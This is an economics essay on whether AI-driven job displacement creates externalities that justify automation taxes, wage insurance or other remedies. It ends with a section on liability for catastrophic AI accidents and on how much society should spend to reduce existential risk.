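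They do not claim that AI caused the gap. The two groups of occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the comparison accounts for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them, which higher interest rates would not explain.

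Unemployment figures show less of an effect. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national household survey to check whether recent graduates' unemployment jumped in June, July and August 2026. They found no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to graduates' unemployment rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

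These results are compatible because employment in exposed occupations can fall without unemployment rising. For example, a graduate who cannot get a job in software may take one in a shop. She is employed, but she earns less than she would have in software and may lose the chance of a career in it.

White-collar employment as a whole also looks weak. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two groups that study work and skills. The report found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would have produced. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap, according to the report. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg,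 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects another year of little hiring or firing.

Two of these findings matter for policy. Firms have cut young people's jobs mainly by hiring less, so a remedy that covers only layoffs would miss most of those affected. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that firms have adjusted employment rather than base pay. The translator could protect her job by cutting her fee, but there is little sign that young workers are accepting lower pay to keep theirs.

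### Workers who cannot borrow

In the earlier example, a displaced worker who could not borrow would give up $1.67 next year for a dollar now. Suppose that automating one more job lowers workers' incomes by $1 this year, while they look for new work, and raises them by $1.30 next year, when they have moved to jobs that the machines make more productive. A firm that discounts at the market interest rate of 5 per cent will automate the job, because $1.30 next year is worth about $1.24 today. But that $1.30 is worth only 78 cents today to the displaced worker, so she would prefer the firm to wait even if she received all of it.

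In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) built a model around this difference. Workers in an automated occupation get only occasional chances to leave it. Some of those who leave spend time unemployed or retraining, and all who leave permanently lose some productivity because their old skills do not fully transfer. Their incomes fall and then partly recover, so they want to borrow in the meantime. If they reach their borrowing limit, firms automate too quickly, because each firm discounts its profits at the market interest rate, which is set by people who are not short of money.

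The result does not depend on a preference for equality. Beraja and Zorzi's planner slows automation even when it weights people's welfare so that it would not redistribute money in an efficient economy. In the simplest version of the model, taxing automation and using programmes to influence workers' moves between occupations makes the displaced workers better off and leaves everyone else as well off as before.

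They then fitted a richer version of the model to the American economy, including how wages in different occupations have changed since 1980. Half of the eventual automation takes 16 years without a tax and 22 years under the best policy. The tax on investment in automation starts at about 5 per cent, rises to between 6 and 7 per cent over a decade, and falls to roughly zero by year 25.

This policy is worth as much to workers in automated occupations as a permanent 0.80 per cent rise in consumption, or $400 a year for someone who spends $50,000. Other workers lose the equivalent of 0.19 per cent, and new generations lose 0.08 per cent. The overall gain is 0.20 per cent. Some people lose because the government uses the tax without the employment programmes, so the case for the policy depends on adding up gains and losses across people.

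The direction of this result is more certain than its size. In the published version, the overall gain stays between 0.19 and 0.29 per cent when Beraja and Zorzi vary their main assumptions, including one test in which automation wears out as fast as AI software might. But in an earlier draft, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) estimated the gain at about 4 per cent. They also found that the gain grows if automated workers' wages fall behind faster than they did after 1980, which could happen with AI.

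Korinek and Stiglitz offer one interpretation of the Great Depression in which credit limits may have done much more damage. Around the start of the twentieth century, better farming methods drove down crop prices and farm incomes. Farmers needed money to move to the cities, but their land had lost value and they could not borrow. They stayed and bought less from urban manufacturers, so city workers suffered too.

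### Jobs that pay more than the next best one

Many employees earn more than they could get elsewhere, and cannot save their jobs by offering to work for less. An employer may pay extra so that staff work hard and stay, or a union contract or licensing rule may keep pay high. Economists call the extra pay a rent. Higher pay for dangerous work or scarce skills is not a rent, because it reflects a real cost.

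Suppose an office worker earns $54 an hour and could earn $40 elsewhere. A machine that does her work for $45 an hour saves her employer $9. But it uses $45 of resources to free time worth $40, so the country loses $5. The employer's saving comes out of the $14 rent that the worker used to receive. If the machine cost $30 an hour, the employer would save $24 and the country would gain $10.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, show that firms have a reason to choose such jobs for automation. For work of the same quantity and quality, automation is wasteful when

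wage in the job > cost of the machine > average wage for those workers

A wage includes a rent when it exceeds what the worker's time is worth elsewhere. The larger the rent, the more a firm saves by removing the job, and the wider the range of machines that cost less than the wage but more than the worker's time is worth. Without rents, the highest wages go to the scarcest skills, so firms that automate those jobs first save the most resources.

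They tested this on American data from 1980 to 2016. Among workers with similar characteristics, automation reduced wages most for those between the 70th and 95th wage percentiles, who are likely to hold jobs with large rents. They also estimated rents more directly from pay differences between industries and occupations, how much people lost after displacement, and how rarely people quit. On average, automation removed people from jobs that paid about 35 per cent more than their time was worth elsewhere.

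Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the cost savings from automation would have raised productivity by 3 per cent over those 36 years. Wasteful choices about which jobs to automate offset 60 to 90 per cent of that, leaving a gain of 0.3 to 1.3 per cent. If these numbers are right, most of what firms saved by automating was not a saving for the country.

The estimate depends on separating rents from pay for skill. If well-paid workers had skills the data do not record, the machines that replaced them saved more than Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate. They assume that rents do not shrink when a machine threatens the job. They acknowledge that the waste disappears if workers and employers bargain efficiently over both pay and staffing, because the office worker would then accept a pay cut to $44 and keep her job.

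Their data also end before generative AI. Beginners rarely have the best-paid jobs in their group, so rents probably explain less of the recent fall in employment among young workers. Rents could matter more if AI starts to replace experienced lawyers or programmers.

### Costs that fall on the treasury

A layoff can also cost the government money in lost taxes and extra benefits. This loss can make automation wasteful even when wages are free to fall.

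Suppose a clerk values a day at home at $10. She pays 20 per cent of her wage in tax and would receive $14 a day in unemployment benefit if she lost her job. She needs $24 a day after tax to make work worthwhile, so she will accept no less than $30 before tax. An employer can save money by replacing her with an AI service that costs $25 a day, even though this uses $25 of resources to free a day of her time worth only $10.

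| | Change when AI replaces the clerk |
|---|---|
| Employer | +$5 |
| Clerk | $0 |
| Treasury | −$20 |
| Net result | −$15 |

The treasury loses $6 in tax and pays $14 in benefits. The clerk and her employer have no reason to consider either sum when they decide whether she stays.

The size of this waste depends on how long she is out of work. If she moves straight to another job at the same pay, the government loses no revenue. If AI shifts income from wages to profits without putting anyone out of work, tax revenue can fall with no matching loss of output. When $100 moves from wages taxed at 30 per cent to profits taxed at 20 per cent, shareholders keep $10 that the government used to collect. The government may need to raise that money elsewhere, perhaps by taxing profits more, but the $10 does not measure damage done by AI.

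### Harms outside the wage

Korinek and Stiglitz note that jobs give people meaning as well as money. They suggest that unless attitudes to work change, subsidising jobs may do more good than giving people the same amount of money directly. Losing a job can also damage a worker's health or strain her family.

Whether these harms are externalities depends on whether the worker and her employer can bargain over them. If the clerk would give up $15 a day to avoid the stress of unemployment, and her wage can fall, she can offer to work for $15 less. Her employer then has to take her stress into account when deciding whether to replace her with the machine. If her wage cannot fall, he can ignore her stress, which makes it an externality. The same is true of the months she would spend looking for work and the skills she would no longer use.

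A laid-off worker's children don't bargain with her employer. If they do worse at school because the family has to move, that harm is a technological externality, as smoke is. It could justify a charge if researchers can measure it and show that the layoff caused it. But the charge should be on the layoff rather than on AI, because the children suffer just as much if the employer moves the job abroad.

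Entry-level jobs also train people for better ones, and this benefit can be lost. Suppose AI can do a trainee's work for $20,000 a year. The trainee could earn $40,000 elsewhere, but a year in the job would add $25,000 to the value of her future earnings. She should be willing to work for as little as $15,000, so hiring her instead of buying the AI would produce a net gain of $5,000. If she can't live on $15,000 and can't borrow, or if the minimum wage is higher, the firm buys the AI and the gain is lost. The Burning Glass report warns that young workers could miss this kind of experience. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average.

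### Insurance, loans and charges for layoffs

When workers cannot borrow, the most direct remedy is to lend to them. An interest-free loan of $20 lets the worker who earns $60 this year and $100 next year spend $80 in both. Private lenders hesitate because she has no job and may not find one. A government can take more of that risk and collect repayments through the tax system once her income recovers.

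Wage insurance helps with lasting losses by paying a displaced worker part of the difference between her old wage and her new one, usually for a limited time. If she earned $65,000 and now earns $45,000, a scheme that covers half the difference pays her $10,000 a year. She receives nothing until she takes a job, so she has less reason to stay unemployed than she would with ordinary benefits. She also has less reason to hold out for a better-paid job, which is why such schemes cover only part of the loss.

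Beraja and Zorzi estimate that for direct payments to help displaced workers as much as their automation tax would, the government would have to give each worker about $19,000 on average, or roughly $1.1 trillion in total. If it charged other workers only as much as the automation tax would have cost them, it would be about $923 billion short. By comparison, Congress budgeted $551 million in 2022 for Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helps American workers who lose their jobs to imports. A government could raise the missing money from the people who gain from automation, but they would then be worse off than under the automation tax.

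The natural remedy for costs that fall on the treasury is experience-rated unemployment insurance, in which employers who lay off more people pay higher contributions. If the clerk's employer had to pay $20 for each day of unemployment he caused, the $25 AI service would cost him $45, so he would keep her at $30 and avoid a wasteful switch. If the service cost $8, he would pay $28 and still switch, which is efficient because the service costs less than the $10 her day at home is worth. Beraja and Zorzi suggest severance pay or higher payroll taxes after automation layoffs, and note that American employers already face such costs after some other layoffs.

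These remedies would do little for most of the young people in the 2026 data. A graduate who was never hired has no previous wage to insure and no employer to charge for laying her off. Charging for layoffs could even make firms more reluctant to hire her. Cutting payroll taxes on entry-level jobs or subsidising apprenticeships would encourage firms both to hire workers and to keep them. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, wants the government to aim for full employment rather than rely on cash payments. According to Irwin and Brown, he would use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

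Rents are harder to deal with. In the office worker's case, a tax of $14 an hour on the machine would equal her rent, so it would block the $45 machine and allow the $30 one. But the right tax differs from job to job, and to set it officials would have to know what each worker could earn elsewhere. A flat $14 tax would also protect workers who receive no rent and block machines that were really cheaper. Where a licensing rule creates the rent without protecting anyone, it would be simpler to change the rule.

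The part of job loss that is only a transfer calls for ordinary redistribution. Korinek and Stiglitz favour taxing the windfall that AI brings to the owners of existing capital. The owners have already invested, so the tax cannot discourage that investment. But officials may struggle to separate old capital from new, and owners who expect another such tax will invest less.

Bastani and Waldenström are more cautious about how much redistribution AI requires today. They find no clear downward trend in labour's share of national income in most rich countries, though it has fallen in the United States. In 2024 they saw no need for dramatic changes to wage taxes. They also warn that a universal basic income, a regular payment to every adult, would be very expensive and could discourage study and work.

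### Why economists have proposed robot taxes

The best-known models that support a robot tax justify it as a way to redistribute income, not as a correction for an externality. In these models, the government wants to help low-paid workers but cannot observe who has low earning ability, so it has to tax income instead, which discourages people from earning it. A tax on robots raises demand for the workers they would replace, which narrows the wage gap before income tax. The government can then redistribute less through the income tax, but some output is lost.

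Bastani and Waldenström survey several of these models. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) find that the government should tax robots while today's routine workers, who cannot move into other occupations, are still working, and end the tax once they retire. Costinot and Werning (2023) use estimates of how robots affect wages and find that the best tax is small and adds little benefit if income taxes are already well designed. They also identify conditions under which the tax should fall as automation advances. Thuemmel (2023) finds that the government should subsidize robots when they are expensive and tax them when they become cheap, but that a better income tax would achieve nearly all the gain.

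If a government could give every displaced worker money without discouraging anyone from working, these models would no longer support a robot tax, but smoke would still justify a pollution tax. The pollution tax would also remain after the current generation of neighbours retired, if others moved in. The robot tax substitutes for transfers that the government cannot make without discouraging work. Beraja and Zorzi identify a real inefficiency, but it comes from slow moves between jobs and limits on borrowing, and the tax they propose also disappears once workers have had time to adjust.

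All these taxes are hard to put into practice because the law has to define a robot. The definition is even harder for software, since the same AI model can replace a clerk in one office and help a clerk in another. Bastani and Waldenström conclude that robot taxes are unlikely to be part of a well-designed tax system in the near future. A government can avoid some of the problem by reducing the tax breaks it already gives, as South Korea did when it cut its tax credit for investment in automation. Beraja and Zorzi say their results may call only for a temporary cut in such subsidies, not an additional tax.

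### Current proposals to tax AI

Most of the American proposals that Faivre and Cen describe would share the gains from AI rather than discourage displacement. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to start a public wealth fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed an American Equity Fund that would distribute gains from owning AI capital. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to contribute to a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental protection.

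A public fund that holds shares in AI companies would also give workers who own no shares some of the hedge that shareholders have. But if it paid every citizen the same dividend, only a small part would reach the people who had lost most. A one-time tax on shares would not change what firms pay to use AI afterward, so it would not stop them from automating a job. That is an advantage when the aim is to offset the transfer, but the tax would do nothing to correct the waste from rents or layoffs.

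A tax on AI use, by contrast, would be better at raising revenue than at slowing displacement. Faivre and Cen point to work by Korinek and Lockwood that considers taxes on AI services and on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Such a tax could replace some lost payroll revenue, and firms already measure tokens for billing. But a hospital that used AI to help its nurses would pay the same rate as a company that used it to replace its clerks, even though Brynjolfsson and colleagues find flat or rising employment where AI mainly complements workers.

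Lawmakers who would rather charge firms for layoffs or expand wage insurance may still find a tax on AI companies easier to pass. Congress can pass major tax bills by simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most regulation needs enough votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Lawmakers could then spend the revenue on wage insurance, or use it to cut payroll taxes on the entry-level jobs that firms have stopped filling.

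## Whether layoffs destroy the demand that other firms live on

Laid-off workers are also customers. When an employer replaces its clerks with AI, the shops and phone companies the clerks bought from lose sales. The employer has no reason to count those losses when it decides how much to automate. If every employer reasons this way, firms might automate so much that their owners end up poorer along with their former staff.

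*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, March 2026, revised June 2026) models the harm that one firm's layoffs do to other firms' revenue. Beraja and Zorzi had earlier studied the harm to workers who cannot borrow. The paper concludes that a Pigouvian tax on automation would correct the harm to other firms, but that basic income, profit taxes and retraining would not.

### Seven firms that share their customers

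The model has N identical firms in one industry. Each firm has L tasks, and each task yields one unit of output whether a worker or an AI system does it. A worker costs w per task and AI costs c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Firm i automates a share α_i of its tasks, starting with the easiest. Integrating AI into the next task costs k · α_i, where k measures how quickly this cost rises as the firm automates more.

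A laid-off worker recovers a share η of the lost wage from a new job, benefits or other sources. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's product, and owners spend none of theirs on it. Each automated task therefore reduces spending on the product by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The industry still makes and sells the same quantity, so the price has to fall. All the firms charge the same price, so each of them loses ℓ/N whenever any firm automates a task. If ᾱ is the average rate of automation, firm i's profit is

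π_i = Π₀ + L(s · α_i − ℓ · ᾱ − k · α_i²/2)

where Π₀ is what it would earn if nobody automated.

A firm keeps automating until the saving on the next task only just covers the cost of integrating it plus the firm's own share of the lost revenue. If the firms chose one rate together to maximise their combined profit, they would count all of ℓ. The two rates are

market rate = (s − ℓ/N)/k

jointly best rate = (s − ℓ)/k

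Each firm ignores the revenue its rivals lose, so the corrective tax equals that loss, ℓ(1 − 1/N) per automated task.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with w = 1, c = 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3, k = 1 and N = 7. The saving s is 0.7 per task. Each automated task reduces the industry's revenue by ℓ = 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35, of which the firm that automates bears 0.05. Firms automate 65 per cent of tasks, while the rate that is best for them jointly is 35 per cent. A tax of 0.30 per automated task would lower automation to that rate.

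If the wage is $100 a task, the tax is $30. When every firm automates 65 per cent of its tasks, each earns $4.50 less per task, averaged over all its tasks, than if they all stopped at 35 per cent. But a firm that cut back to 35 per cent on its own would lose another $4.50 per task, because it would give up $21 in wage savings to avoid $15 of integration costs and recover $1.50 of revenue. Each firm therefore automates 65 per cent whatever the others do, even if they all foresee the result.

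Competition widens the gap. A monopolist would bear the whole loss of revenue and automate only 35 per cent. With very many firms, each would ignore almost all of the loss and automate 70 per cent, twice the rate that is best for firms jointly.

### Why most policies leave the gap open

Basic income fails in the model because it adds the same amount to spending however much a firm automates. It raises Π₀, but automating the next task still saves the firm $70 and costs it $5 in revenue. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that the higher profits could attract new firms, and with more competitors each firm would automate more.

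A profit tax fails for a different reason. It does not change the level of automation that maximises a firm's profit. A 30 per cent tax takes 30 per cent of the wage saving, but it also reduces the firm's loss from lower revenue and integration costs by 30 per cent.

Retraining and worker equity do change the rates. The table shows what each policy would do in the seven-firm example.

| Policy | Market rate | Jointly best rate | Gap in percentage points |
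|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Basic income or profit tax | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Retraining that doubles η to 0.6 | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% | 26 |
| Automation tax of 0.30 | 35% | 35% | 0 |

Retraining narrows the gap mainly by raising the jointly best rate of automation, because workers who find good new jobs go on spending. It does not slow automation. Sharing profits with workers slows it a little, since a firm's revenue then depends partly on what workers spend from their share. But they spend only half of that income on the industry's product, so even giving them every dollar of profit leaves most of the gap. No firm would share profits voluntarily, because with seven firms, one that gave its workers a dollar would get back about seven cents in sales.

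Firms could also agree to automate less, but the agreement would be hard to maintain. If six of the seven agreed, they would each automate 40 per cent of their tasks, while the seventh would still automate 65 per cent and benefit from the higher price. Each of the six would also gain by breaking the agreement, and the others could not easily check how many tasks it had automated.

The tax becomes a subsidy if displaced workers find better-paid work. Suppose they earn 20 per cent more than before, so that η = 1.2 and ℓ = −0.10. Each automated task then adds to the industry's revenue, but the firm that automates receives only a seventh of the gain. Firms automate 71 per cent of tasks, although 80 per cent would be best for them all, and the right policy is a subsidy of about $9 a task. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this case is unlikely in the near term, because displaced workers have usually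 suffered large and lasting earnings losses. They accept that data centres and energy projects could create better-paid jobs.

### Where the missing spending goes

The money that workers lose in a layoff goes to someone else. Suppose a layoff moves $70 from a worker to the owners of her firm. She spends $60 less and saves $10 less, while the owners spend $30 more and save $40 more. Total spending falls by $30 and total saving rises by the same amount. The extra saving pushes interest rates down until someone borrows the $30 to build a house or equip a factory, which returns total spending to its original level.

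The shops that served the worker have lost sales, but the builders and the businesses that serve the owners have gained as much. If this shift in spending is the only effect, the harm to other firms is a pecuniary externality, and standard theory gives no reason to tax it.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this objection. In March they wrote that their externality persists even when credit markets are complete, but in the June version they call the objection "correct in a frictionless economy" and note that they cannot answer it with their model, which has no saving or interest rate. They now base the case for the tax on the possibility that interest rates are too close to zero to fall far enough, or that displaced workers cannot borrow. They consider either condition sufficient.

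The first condition would make the loss real. Savers can hold cash instead of lending at a loss, so rates cannot fall far below zero. If nobody borrows the extra $30 even at the lowest possible rate, no one else's gain offsets the shops' loss.

The United States has not recently been in that position. The Federal Reserve ended 2025 with its target rate between 3.5 and 3.75 per cent, which left room for large cuts. Altiorem's *Modeling ghost GDP*, a research summary with data to early 2026, puts unemployment at 4.4 per cent, and the payroll records described earlier show total employment still growing. The room to cut rates could disappear in a severe slump, as it did when the Fed cut them by more than five percentage points between 2007 and the end of 2008.

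Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, expect the threat to demand to come later. In their model, automation reduces workers' share of income and can cause a slump, which the central bank can turn into a boom by cutting rates. At first, heavy investment in automation raises the natural rate of interest, the rate consistent with full employment. Once that effect fades, weak spending by workers pulls the natural rate down, possibly below zero. Until then, they expect AI to make it harder for the central bank to support employment without raising inflation.

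Even when interest rates are well above zero and can be cut, the spending that returns may go to the wrong sectors. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026) studies an economy in which firms cannot cut wages. AI then causes unemployment unless the central bank supports demand, but lower interest rates raise spending everywhere, not just in the sector that is losing jobs. Some workers may stay idle while firms elsewhere cannot find staff. This mismatch is a real waste, though it comes from rigid wages and slow moves between jobs.

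The second condition, that displaced workers cannot borrow, is easier to believe. The young workers whose employment has fallen have had little time to save or to buy a house they could borrow against. SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the United States and Britain since 2022. But people in their early twenties earn a small share of national wages, so their lost spending has little effect on most firms' sales.

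A worker's inability to borrow also doesn't justify a tax set at ℓ(1 − 1/N). It makes her own loss worse, but it does not stop interest rates from falling or other people from spending. The waste is the one Greenwald and Stiglitz identified, in which money moves away from someone who needs it more. That waste would arise even if her employer were a monopolist, and its size would depend on how badly she needed the money. The tax would be zero for a monopolist and would not vary with her need. If the case for taxing automation rests on borrowing limits, it is Beraja and Zorzi's case, and the tax should follow their formula.

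The argument based on near-zero interest rates has a different problem, because it undermines the model's ranking of policies. If the waste consists of goods that firms could make but cannot sell, extra spending from any source reduces it. A basic income financed by government borrowing would add to spending directly. If it added enough to restore full employment with rates above zero, there would be no lost demand left for an automation tax to correct. Basic income ranks last in the model only because the test is whether a policy changes the rate of automation.

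### Whether owners buy what workers bought

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also argue that the spending will not return to the firms that lost it. Wealthy owners already have the groceries and phones they want, so they put extra income into luxuries, shares or property. A supermarket chain cannot quickly switch to building yachts, because its shops, brand and staff suit its present customers.

Both points are plausible, and both can be true without any lasting waste. If owners buy yachts, yacht builders gain what supermarkets lose. The real loss is the time that shops stand empty and staff go without work while the economy adjusts. This loss could be large if the change is sudden, but it would depend on how quickly people find new work and buildings are put to new uses, which the corrective tax does not measure.

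The American record does not support the stronger claim that money paid to owners is not spent on consumption. According to Altiorem, labour's share of output outside farming fell to 54.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. Yet consumer spending has risen from about 60 per cent of GDP in the 1960s, when labour's share was much higher, to 68 per cent. These national totals cannot show which shops gained or lost, and AI may shift income from workers to owners much faster than in the past.

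Forecasts of a slump depend heavily on this point. In Altiorem's mildest scenario, moving about 16 million workers into precarious jobs would cut wages by $160 billion and GDP by about 1 per cent. The lost wages are about 0.5 per cent of GDP, so each dollar of lost wages would have to reduce output by about two dollars. That could happen if interest rates were stuck at zero, but it is much less likely if owners spend or lend what workers no longer receive.

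### What the buyers gain

In the model, over-automation is a deadweight loss that leaves both workers and owners worse off. But the calculation counts only wages and profits. It leaves out buyers, who get the same amount of product at a lower price when the industry is 65 per cent automated than when it is 35 per cent automated.

With a wage of $100, moving from 35 to 65 per cent lowers the price by $10.50 a unit. The table gives the change per task, averaged over all tasks.

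| | Change when automation rises from 35% to 65% |
|---|---|
| Firms' revenue | −$10.50 |
| Firms' costs | $6.00 lower |
| Owners | −$4.50 |
| Workers' income | −$21.00 |
| Loss as the model measures it | −$25.50 |
| Buyers, from the lower price | +$10.50 |
| Net result | −$15.00 |

About 41 per cent of the measured loss is therefore a transfer to buyers. The owners' loss comes entirely from the lower price, because their costs fell by $6. Some buyers are also workers or owners, which changes who gains but not the total. The claim that everyone loses depends on leaving out the buyers' gain.

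The remaining $15 is a real loss if displaced workers have nothing else useful to do. The extra automation uses $24 worth of computing and integration work. If workers recover income through new jobs, they produce $9 worth of output there. If they recover it through unemployment benefits, taxpayers pay that $9 and the net loss is $24.

This is the problem of the translator with no other work, and it does not depend on how much rival firms sell. If workers spent none of their income on the industry's product, ℓ and the corrective tax would be zero, but a machine that displaced someone into idleness would waste just as much. If workers instead valued the free time as much as the wages they lost, their spending would still fall and the tax in the model would still be $30, but it would prevent extra automation that now had a net gain of $6.

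Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider what happens if wages can fall. A lower wage reduces the saving from automation, and if it falls to the cost of AI, firms stop automating. They call this cure Pyrrhic because it impoverishes the people who keep their jobs. That is a reasonable judgement about fairness, but a wage that can fall does correct the inefficiency, as it did for the translator.

Firms' neglect of buyers matters even more when AI raises output. If an AI system produces more than the worker it replaces, each firm automates further, hoping to take sales from its rivals, an effect called business stealing. All the firms do the same, so their market shares do not change. In the model, this widens the gap between the automation rate firms choose and the jointly best rate, which stays the same. The extra goods lower the price, so total revenue does not rise and the firms gain nothing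 from them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates the real gains to consumers here, and they do not claim that better AI lowers welfare overall.

Those gains could be large. In ProMarket, a site about competition and regulation, Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron forecast that AI will eliminate about 20 million American jobs, add roughly $2 trillion to output in the long run and lower prices. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent by 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed and annual growth reaches 15 per cent. At that pace, output would rise by a third in just over two years, enough to keep total wages at their original level despite labour's smaller share. Individual workers could still lose all their earnings,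 but an analysis that holds output fixed would miss most of the change.

A better defence of the model is that prices often fall slowly. If firms respond to weak sales by cutting production instead of prices, buyers do not gain the $10.50, and the lost revenue may be a real loss. Falling prices can also bankrupt firms that owe fixed sums. The model includes neither debts nor unsold goods, so it cannot show how large these losses would be.

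### How others have responded

Economists have so far said more about the general worry than about this model. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas worked through several models of an economy in which AI displaces workers and spending falls. He concluded that growth would probably not turn negative, because that would require assumptions that are too extreme. Under milder assumptions, weak demand can still pull growth towards the low end of current forecasts, but he thinks governments have tools to counteract it.

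Political writers were more receptive to the model. Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, recognised in it Marx's idea that competition forces each firm into choices that harm all firms. Tax Research UK's *AI automation will not be our salvation* (2026) stressed the finding that more competition makes the problem worse.

In Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, the basic income campaigner Scott Santens objects that the model treats basic income as a constant, which by definition cannot change what firms do. He also argues that a regular payment would raise η, because people who have it can afford to retrain, start a business or wait for a better job. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas had warned that their result did not cover every form of basic income.

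Santens is right about the assumption, but the effect on η could go either way. Someone who can afford to wait may find a better job, or may stay out of work longer. He cites research by Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu on Alaska's annual dividend, which found no effect on total employment and a small rise in part-time work. This is reassuring about work in general but doesn't show whether displaced workers recover more of their old wages. Some of the gap would remain unless η reached 1.

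His other, deeper objection is that automation harms other businesses only because people depend on jobs for their income. He concludes that the remedy is to weaken that link and let automation proceed. That remedy fits the evidence on buyers' gains better than a tax meant to slow automation does. He would still tax automation, along with land and financial transactions, but to pay for the dividend.

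### The model's limits and its last stage

The model covers one industry in one period. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this understates the problem, since laid-off workers also spend less in every other industry. But adding those industries would weaken their result about competition. Even a phone company with no rivals loses only what its former staff spent on phones, so it would ignore nearly all the spending its layoffs removed. Adding more periods would tend to lower the tax over time, because displaced workers gradually find new work and η rises. They also warn that one country's tax could drive automation abroad.

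Their main test is whether profits fall during mass layoffs, since a technology that cuts costs should normally raise profits. They say displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to have this effect, and describe their contribution as identifying "a structural vulnerability rather than diagnosing an active crisis". Falling profits would be weak evidence, because when several firms adopt the same cheap technology, competition can pass the savings on to customers and leave the firms earning less than before, even though nothing is wasted. Unsold output and idle workers at a time of near-zero interest rates would be better evidence.

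Their advice changes once AI can do nearly all work cheaply. Suppose k falls from 1 to 0.2 in the seven-firm example, so that integrating AI becomes much easier. The wage saving on every task now exceeds the whole industry's loss of revenue plus the cost of integration. Each firm chooses full automation, which would also maximise their combined profit, so there is no gap between the two for a tax to correct.

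The remaining problem is that workers do not recover their lost wages. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas then recommend a basic income paid for by a tax on profits. The profit tax still does not change how much firms automate, which was a weakness before but is now an advantage. The $30 automation tax would not change the amount of automation either, so a government that already had that tax could keep it and use the revenue to help pay for the basic income.

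## Catastrophic accidents and what liability can charge for

Accidents to third parties are the clearest technological externality among the harms of AI. When an AI system helps a terrorist build a weapon, the victims did not buy the service or agree to the risk, and the harm reaches them directly instead of through prices. Nobody gains the years of life they lose, whereas most of the pay a worker loses when AI takes over her job goes to someone else.

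Some losses after an accident are still transfers. If a cyberattack closes an online shop for a day and its customers buy from a rival, the rival gains much of what the shop loses. But the hours engineers spend restoring the shop's computers are a loss that no one else's gain offsets, because the engineers could have spent that time on other work.

### The part that developers and customers already bear

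Developers have some reason of their own to prevent accidents. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that users who suffer harm can demand compensation, switch to a competitor or stop using AI. If a service would be worth $50 to a customer but she expects it to do her $5 of harm, she will pay only $45 for it, so the developer can gain up to $5 by making it safe. This incentive works poorly if customers cannot see the risk, and bystanders have no such influence over the developer.

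A large enough disaster would also kill the developer's own staff and owners. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil compares a 50 per cent chance of making $100 billion with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The developer expects to gain $50 billion and would give little weight to a one-in-a-million risk to its owners' lives. But if each of the world's 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, the expected loss is $80 billion. The bet is bad for the world unless people outside the firm gain more than $30 billion from it.

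American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies this figure to AI. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per head in the United States, about $85,000, because avoiding the risk protects several decades of life.

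Suppose a firm with 5,000 employees exposes every American to that 1 per cent risk. Avoiding it is worth $500 million to the employees and about $34 trillion to the 340 million people in the country. Even if the firm cared as much about its employees' lives as they did, it would ignore nearly all of the harm.

How much to spend also depends on how much risk the money removes. In Jones's model, the best share of GDP to spend, s, satisfies

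s/(1 − s) = η · δ · v

Here δ is the risk of extinction, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With δ = 1 per cent, η = 0.01 and v = 180, the answer is about 1.8 per cent of GDP. In most of the cases Jones tried, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year was worthwhile even if future generations were given no weight. The exceptions were cases where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

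Jones's figures concern what a whole society should spend, so they do not show what any one developer should pay. That amount depends on how much risk the developer adds.

### Negligence and strict liability

Tort law covers civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. Under a negligence rule, a developer pays for an accident only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

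Suppose a developer serves q customers and spends x on precautions for each. Let h(x) be the expected harm to third parties per customer, and B(q) the total value of the service after running costs. The net benefit to society is

B(q) − q · [x + h(x)]

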